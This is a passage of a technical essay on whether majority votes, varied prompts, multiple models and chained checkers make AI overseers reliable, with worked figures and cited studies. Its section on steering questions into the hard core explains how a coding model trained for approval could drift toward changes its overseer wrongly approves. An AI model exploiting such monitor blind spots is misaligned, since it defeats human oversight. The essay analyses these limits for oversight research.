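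Gopalan and colleagues' version of the lemma allows any such class and distribution. For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, at least one of the following holds.

- A threshold on the average verdict of about 300 prompts, ignoring constants, gives the right answer on at least 95% of questions.
- There is a weighting of the questions, with density at least 10%, on which no prompt is right more than 60% of the time.

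If there are only 20 prompts, the 300 include repeats, and the average is a weighted vote over the 20. The threshold need not be one half. Suppose 90% of the prompts approve safe code and 60% approve unsafe code. A majority vote would approve both, but a 75% threshold would approve only the safe code.

Both statements can hold at once. Consider two overseers, each with 300 prompts. Every prompt is right on the same 90% of questions and on 60% of the others, so its accuracy is 96%. The other questions form a hard core of density 10%. The first overseer's prompts make their mistakes independently, and a majority vote is right on more than 99.9% of all questions. The second overseer's prompts all give the same answers, so a majority vote is right on 96%, like any single prompt.

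A blind spot is a set of inputs on which the overseer stays at or below chance even when it is called repeatedly or with varied prompts, so votes over prompts must fail there as well as single prompts. We can model this by using such votes as the predictors. The lemma then gives either an accurate average of about 300 votes or a weighting of the inputs, with density at least 10%, on which no vote is right more than 60% of the time.

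### Finding the weighting

The weighting is easy to compute given enough questions with known correct verdicts. Running 20 prompts on 5,000 questions takes 100,000 calls. Standard software can then find the densest weighting on which no prompt exceeds 60% accuracy by solving a linear program with 5,000 variables and one accuracy constraint for each prompt.

A boosting loop can also find a hard core, and researchers already use boosting with prompts. In *Language models are weak learners*, Manikandan, Jiang and Kolter (2023) had a language model summarise labelled examples drawn according to the current weights. They then used each summary as a template for classifying other examples.

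*PromptBoosting* (2022) is closer to the overseer example because it uses a fixed set of prompts, typically ten. Each round draws one at random and learns how to translate the model's output into a label, using the current weights on the examples. Extra rounds need no extra calls to the model because the method can reuse its outputs for the ten prompts. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead chooses a new collection of prompts in each round, with more weight on the examples that the previous collection got wrong.

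The last two methods use forms of AdaBoost, so finding a dense hard core with them would require replacing the reweighting rule with a smooth one, such as SmoothBoost's.

### Correct labels

All of these methods need correct labels, but an overseer is most useful for questions that nobody has labelled. The weights for 5,000 old questions do not settle whether a new question is in the hard core. In the boosting rules, a question's weight depends on which prompts get it right, so computing the weight requires the correct verdict.

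Disagreement between prompts can sometimes reveal the hard core without labels. In the first of the two overseers above, the prompts split roughly 60 to 40 on the hard core and agree everywhere else. The second overseer's prompts agree on every question, so their answers don't distinguish the hard core from the rest.

Wrong labels can also produce a false hard core. If every prompt is perfect but 5% of the labels are wrong, each prompt appears to err on 5% of questions. The mislabelled questions, together with an equal number of correctly labelled ones, look like a hard core of density 10%.

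Good labels are hard to get for difficult judgements. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals and used the scores to decide which of two proposals was better. They estimated that researchers initially agreed 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their differences in pairs and the team kept only the ratings given with strong confidence. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score.

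In August 2026, the best model matched the labels on 60% of these pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. For the models tested, equal weights on all 92 pairs form a hard core of density 1 at γ = 0.1. But label errors may explain part of the low match rate. If 23% of the labels were wrong at random, a model that was right on 69% of the pairs would match only 60% of the labels.

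### Other limits of the model

The lemma guarantees a dense hard core only for yes-or-no verdicts, but many overseers give grades or written comments. Developers can split a grade into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the work deserves at least 3 out of 5, but each question may have a different hard core. A task with many good answers also becomes a yes-or-no problem if the overseer judges one proposed answer at a time, as Watts and Sokol's checkers do.

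The hard core depends on the set of prompts. Adding prompts cannot increase the maximum density of a hard core, and one good prompt may remove it. For example, a model may miss a bug under 20 different prompts to read the code, but find it under a 21st prompt to run the code. A hard core against the 20 prompts is therefore weak evidence about the limits of the model itself.

The lemma also does not provide a description of the hard core that a person could use. If the hard core consists mostly of code that handles dates, developers can send all such code to human reviewers. But if its questions are scattered across many topics with no obvious common feature, a table of weights does little to help developers decide which new questions need a human.

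### Steering questions into the hard core

An overseer's average accuracy depends on the distribution of questions, and those questions may come from a system that benefits from the overseer's mistakes. Suppose developers train a coding model to get its changes approved. Training may then favour the kinds of change that the overseer wrongly approves, even if nobody intended this. An overseer that is 96% accurate on ordinary code could be 60% accurate or worse on this model's code.

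The density of a hard core shows how little the choice of questions must be steered to make an overseer unreliable. When questions are drawn from a hard core of density 10%, no question is more than ten times as likely as usual, yet no prompt gives an accuracy above 60%. For a single prompt with an error rate of 5%, making the questions it gets wrong 20 times as likely makes it wrong every time.

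Christiano's measure of complexity also applies to distributions, as the logarithm of the largest factor by which a distribution raises the probability of any question. Relative to the overseer's normal questions, a hard core of density 10% has a complexity of at most 3.3 bits, and about one in ten normal questions drawn at random would fall in it. An attack that comes up once in 100 million questions has a complexity of 26.6 bits. To rule out a blind spot that rare with 95% confidence by measuring average accuracy, the overseer would have to answer about 300 million labelled questions without a mistake.

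In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers the same difficulty when the overseer is human. In his setting, an AI system called Alice argues that a statement is true and another, Bob, tries to refute it. People answer the small questions on which the argument depends. They are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones, so Bob may change the human answers to any set of at most a fraction ε of questions. If both systems have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that withstands every such change.

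Writing out Bob's set could take far too much space, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob to decide whether a given question belongs to it, which would also avoid having to describe the set in words. Testing the copy on random questions can then show whether it selects too many. But if the debaters have limited computing power, the method can allow only for sets of errors that they can describe efficiently.

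The guarantee also depends on the distribution over which ε is measured, which could be the questions people normally answer or the questions trained debaters end up asking. The debaters may concentrate on strange questions that rarely occur otherwise, and people could be wrong about most of these while still having a low error rate on normal questions.

But allowing for too many errors can make true statements impossible to defend. One comment on Irving's post describes a debate about a single program, with an oracle that determines whether programs ever stop running. Bob is allowed to change the oracle's answers for a tiny fraction of all programs. That may be enough to change every answer relevant to that program, so Alice could lose even when she is right.

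Running the trained debaters shows which questions they ask, but measuring how often people get those questions wrong still requires correct answers. Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε without them. One possibility raised in the discussion is to have larger and more expert teams spend longer on a sample of the questions. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly. This second method bases ε on whether the system can still do useful work instead of on how often people are wrong.

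## Testing whether repeated AI calls will become more reliable

Developers can use a sample of questions with known answers to test whether repeated calls to a model will help before paying for them at scale. They need to know the model's average accuracy and how its success rate, the probability that one fresh call answers correctly, varies from question to question. A majority vote helps only on yes-or-no questions where this rate is above one half. The test has five steps.

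1. Draw a random sample of the questions the system will face in use, and label them with the right answers.
2. Ask the model each question several times, with the same settings as in use, and let no call see another's answer.
3. Estimate how the success rates vary from question to question.
4. Use that spread to predict the accuracy of a vote.
5. Choose what to try next, and test it on labelled questions that played no part in the choice.

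The table gives a rough guide to the last step.

| Result on the labelled sample | What to try |
|---|---|
| most failures are on questions the model usually gets right | more calls |
| another model is usually right where the first one fails | different models |
| right answers appear but lose the vote | an outside check |
| a long task fails because of rare errors in simple steps | smaller subtasks |

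### Three models with the same average accuracy

Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The first has a success rate of 0.8 on every question. The second has a rate of 0.95 on 80% of the questions and 0.2 on the rest. The third is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

If a question has success rate q, the probability that exactly j of nine independent calls are right is C(9, j) qʲ(1 − q)⁹⁻ʲ, where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j calls out of nine. Summing this for j from 5 to 9 gives the success rate of the majority vote, which is 98.0% for q = 0.8, more than 99.99% for q = 0.95 and 2.0% for q = 0.2. The second model's accuracy with nine votes is therefore 0.8 × 99.99% + 0.2 × 2.0%, or 80.4%.

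| Success rates | One call | Three votes | Nine votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on every question | 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| 0.95 on 80% of questions, 0.2 on 20% | 80% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 80% |
| 1 on 80% of questions, 0 on 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The second model is most accurate with only a few votes. Three votes already remove most of the mistakes on its easy questions, and more votes mainly remove its occasional correct answers on the hard ones.

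Voting can also change which model is more accurate. A model with a 0.75 chance of answering each question correctly is less accurate than the second model on a single call, but with nine votes it reaches 95.1%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) reports such a reversal between real models on yes-or-no language tasks.

### What two calls per question reveal

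Success rates estimated from a few calls are noisy. If the model has a success rate of 0.8 on every question and a developer asks each one five times, the model will be right at most twice on about 6% of them. Those questions will look like a blind spot, even though the model is equally reliable on all of them.

Liu shows how much a developer can infer from only two calls per question. Suppose that a model answers 200 questions twice and is right both times on 146, once on 28 and never on 26. Its accuracy is 80%. If all the questions had the same success rate, it would be right both times on about 64% of them, or 128. The excess over 128 measures how much the rates vary. It determines the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the results of two calls on the same question:

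ρ = (b − μ²)/(μ(1 − μ)).

Here μ is the average accuracy and b is the share of questions on which both calls are right. In the example, ρ is (0.73 − 0.64)/0.16, or 0.56. ρ would be 0 if all questions had the same success rate, and 1 if the model were always right or always wrong on each question. The counts in the example are those expected from the second model above.

Liu proves that three votes are certain to beat one call exactly when questions answered correctly in only one of two calls are more than twice as common as questions answered correctly in neither. For a model that is right more than half the time, this means ρ must be below 1 − 1/(2μ), which is 0.375 at 80% accuracy. Of the 200 questions, the first model would answer about 64 correctly once and about 8 in neither call, so it passes because 64 exceeds twice 8 by 48. The second model fails because 28 is 24 less than twice 26.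 Chance can shift these differences by about 20 in either direction, so 200 questions are enough to tell the two models apart.

A model that fails this condition may still benefit from voting, as the second model does with three votes. That model's two-call results are compatible with different sets of success rates. Its rate could be 0.35 on 31% of the questions and 1 on the rest, in which case three votes would lower the accuracy to 77.9% and nine would lower it to 74.5%. Or it could always be wrong on 12% of the questions and have a rate of 0.91 on the rest, in which case three votes would raise the accuracy to 85.8% and nine would raise it to 87.6%.

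By Liu's bounds, these two cases are the extremes for three votes. For very many votes, the same two-call results are consistent with any accuracy from 66% to 94%. Two calls per question therefore give a reasonable estimate of accuracy for a small vote but not for a large one. A developer considering nine votes can make nine calls on each labelled question and count how often the majority is right. For 200 questions, that takes 1,800 calls, which may well cost less than the labels did.

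The test can also miss a blind spot if it uses too few labelled questions. A blind spot that covers 1% of questions will be absent from 13% of random samples of 200, and the predicted accuracy will then be too high.

Finally, a developer should inspect the questions on which every call fails, because the question or its label may be faulty. Several of the hardest items in a test of Colombian law, described below, were about a document that the models had not received.

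### Estimating accuracy is different from selecting an answer

The intraclass correlation also shows how many calls are worth making when the aim is only to measure a model's average accuracy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, take a formula from survey statistics, where people in the same household tend to give similar answers. For this purpose, n calls on one question are worth only

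n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

calls on separate questions. This is the effective sample size, and it can never exceed 1/ρ. For the second model, nine calls on one question are worth 1.6 calls on separate questions, and no number of calls is worth more than 1.8. Asking 200 questions nine times each gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Asking 1,800 questions once each gives 0.9 points.

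Bay and Yearick applied the formula to published logs of two Llama 3 models making 10,000 attempts at each of a set of maths problems. The intraclass correlation was between 0.41 and 0.61, so the 10,000 attempts on a problem were equivalent to about two independent attempts.

The effective sample size does not predict how well a vote will do. The two extreme cases in the previous section have the same ρ and therefore the same effective sample size, but voting harms one and helps the other. A high ρ also does not mean that the calls influence each other. In another log, a small Llama model attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions. Its success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, and the correlation left after controlling for the problem was only 0.0007. The overall ρ of 0.40 came almost entirely from differences in difficulty between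 problems.

The problems in the same log have many possible answers. The model was right on about 27% of its attempts, and it was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. But when Bay and Yearick took the most common answer to each problem, it was right on 45% of them, because the wrong answers were often too scattered for any one of them to outnumber the right answer. For such questions, step 3 of the test should therefore compare how often the model gives the right answer with how often it gives the most common wrong one, rather than with one half.

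At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems. On nearly half of the problems, the model could produce the right answer, but the vote did not select it. The vote's accuracy levelled off after about 64 attempts, so more calls would not have closed this gap.

### Varying the prompt

A developer can try to shrink a blind spot by wording the question differently on each call. This helps only if the prompts fail on different questions, which the developer can't predict from the hard-core lemma for prompts.

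*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested the idea in a competition with 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. The model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem eight times, and a weighted vote chose the answer. With the same prompt for all eight attempts, the average score over 21 runs was 39.3. An equal mix of four prompts, each suggesting a different strategy, scored 38. Two milder mixes scored 40 each.

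The evidence is too weak to support Nitarach's conclusion that prompt diversity makes performance worse. Each mix was run only once, and scores with the unchanged prompt had a standard deviation of 1.7, so all three results are within ordinary variation. They also show no sign of a large benefit. One prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored a promising 41 but then scored 38 and 34 in two repeat runs. The last step of the test therefore needs fresh questions, or at least fresh runs.

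The paper's explanation is that errors at a high sampling temperature are already uncorrelated, so using different prompts cannot help. Its measurements cannot support this, because on any problem where some but not all of N attempts are right, its formula gives a correlation of −1/(N − 1), regardless of how correlated the errors actually are.

Switching to a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, lowered the average score to 31, a much larger change than any prompt produced. Increasing that model's attempts from eight to 32 lowered the score further, to 26, because the competition's fixed time limit left less time for each attempt. More calls can therefore lower the score even where voting works.

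*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found similarly small effects on questions about legal documents. Four models answered each of 30 questions twelve times with a fixed prompt. Votes over three repeated calls changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. One of the models gave the same answer all twelve times on every question, so voting could not change its decisions. Votes over three deliberately varied calls did slightly better on these questions, with gains of 0.19 to 1.11 points, at more than twice the cost for one of the models. On 93 other questions, votes over varied calls lowered one system's accuracy by 1.02 points.

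### Asking different models

Models from different companies might be less likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Source of questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
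| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A developer who combines the best available models from different companies may therefore find that they share more errors than expected.

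Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because models with nothing else in common may choose the same wrong option if it is especially tempting. The comparison with random answers does not distinguish this effect from that of shared training, but both make voting less reliable.

Shared errors also make it risky to use one model's answers as the labels in step 1. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

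Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested a majority vote across 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The average model was right on 74.6% of the questions, the majority vote on 84.3%, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. If the models had each been right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

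The vote was a clear improvement over picking a model at random, but not over using the best model. A few dozen labelled questions might have been enough to tell the strongest models from the weakest. The vote also gave every model equal weight, including two that were right less than 60% of the time. Manrique and colleagues write that no method without labels can recover the models' collective knowledge, but the only such method they report a result for is majority voting.

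At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence of the group's ability, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

Judges on AI panels also make correlated errors. Bay and Yearick cite a 2026 measurement by Guneet Kohli in which nine different judge models had an average error correlation of 0.39. By the formula for effective sample size, nine such judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

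Before adding a model to a vote, a developer can test it on labelled questions that the first model usually gets wrong. Its accuracy on those questions is more informative than its overall accuracy. In a vote of three models, the other two must both be right to correct a mistake by the first.

### Chains of checks

A check can help where a vote fails, because it may identify a right answer that few calls give. The simplest way to use several checks is to accept an answer only if all of them approve it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models how reliable this method is when the checks tend to miss the same errors.

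Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and that an answer is accepted only if it passes five checks. The checks always approve right answers, and each check misses 30% of wrong answers on average. If the misses are independent, all five checks miss a wrong answer with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so 99.8% of the accepted answers are right.

Now suppose that some errors are harder to catch than others, so that the verdicts of two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The first check still misses 30% of wrong answers. Those are disproportionately the hard ones, so the second check misses 51% of them. The fifth check misses 74% of the wrong answers that reach it. The table gives the share of accepted answers that are right.

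| Checks | If misses were independent | With correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

These figures come from a formula and an assumed distribution of miss rates. Han tested the method only on synthetic data, so the table illustrates how misleading it can be to assume independence, but it contains no measurements of a real checker.

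In this example, every error has some chance of being caught, so more checks keep helping, although slowly. If some errors pass every check, reliability has a ceiling. Let p be the share of answers that are right, and w the share of wrong answers that no check catches. However many checks there are, the share of accepted answers that are right stays below

p/(p + (1 − p)w).

With p = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the ceiling is 91%.

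Finding out whether such a ceiling exists takes many calls. Han simulated two checkers. On 10% of errors, the first missed every time and the second missed 97% of the time. The first has a ceiling of 91% and the second has none. Their results were almost identical with five verdicts on each wrong answer and became clearly different only with 50. Estimating the correlation between checks takes only two verdicts per wrong answer.

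Real checkers also reject some right answers, so a long chain of checks can make accepted answers less reliable. In another of Han's examples, each check approves, on average, 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right peaks at 78.7% with five checks and falls to 62.3% with 20. It falls because some wrong answers in the example are almost certain to pass each check, while very few right ones are.

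Han recommends measuring a checker on mistakes made by the model it will check, because other mistakes may be easier for it to catch. Ken Tsui found in 2025 that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when someone else presented them.

Watts and Sokol tested repeated checking and predicted its failure rate in two ways. The first prediction, described earlier, used average approval rates, and the second gave each sample response its own approval rate. On both tasks, the measured failure rate fell between the two predictions, within 1.6 percentage points of each. Six checkers were too few to show which prediction method is better.

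The two methods differ much more for long chains. A failure rate of one in a trillion on the maths task would cost 50 times as much as a single unchecked answer by the first method, and 109 times as much by the second. Neither figure is reliable, because each is based on at most 100 sample responses. A bad response that checkers usually approve could easily be missing from a sample that small and still occur far more often than once in a trillion.

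A check that uses different evidence is less likely to miss the same errors as the model. Examples include running code against tests and passing a proof to a proof checker, although wrong code can still pass a set of tests. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead find the points where several written solutions diverge and ask a model to compare the reasoning there. They trained this model not to favour the more popular side.

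Across four multi-agent systems and four sets of questions, Yang and colleagues' method was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Simply asking a model to judge the answers was slightly less accurate than voting in three of the four systems. On school maths problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the method found the right answer 65% of the time. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the gain may be different for today's leading models.

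### Smaller subtasks

The clearest success for repeated calls is the Towers of Hanoi experiment described earlier, in which a small model made over a million moves without an error. With one call per move, the probability of getting all k moves right falls as (1 − δ)ᵏ. If one call in 1,000 is wrong, that probability is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. Voting on each move made success likely, but only if no move was much harder than the rest.

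Meyerson and colleagues had unusually good conditions for this.

- The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model only had to apply a rule to the current position and never had to plan.
- Each call made one move and saw only the previous move and the current position.
- The right move was known at every step, which made it easy to measure error rates in advance and choose a suitable model.
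- The system discarded responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Among responses longer than about 700 tokens, roughly one in ten was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 among shorter ones.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and it never got the same move wrong twice. This is good evidence that there are few moves on which the model always fails. But the full task could still have contained about 300 of them, and a sample of 10,000 would have missed them all about 5% of the time. A single one would have ruined the run, and the test would have had to cover 95% of all the moves to have a 95% chance of finding it. The successful run is therefore stronger evidence than the test.

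The move that took 18 rounds of voting was nearly a blind spot. In the published samples, two wrong answers came from the same mistake, treating the largest disk on a peg as the top one. But the resulting position was written differently in each, so the system counted their votes separately. The right answer won, and its lead grew when Meyerson and colleagues later drew more samples.

Most tasks do not come with a strategy or an obvious way to split them into steps. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the system had to find the steps itself. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals and on the combined results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication is a favourable case because every subproblem has one right answer that other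 calls can reproduce exactly. For a judgement such as whether a code change is safe, a developer would first have to find subquestions that the model usually gets right, and then check that correct answers to them lead to the correct verdict.
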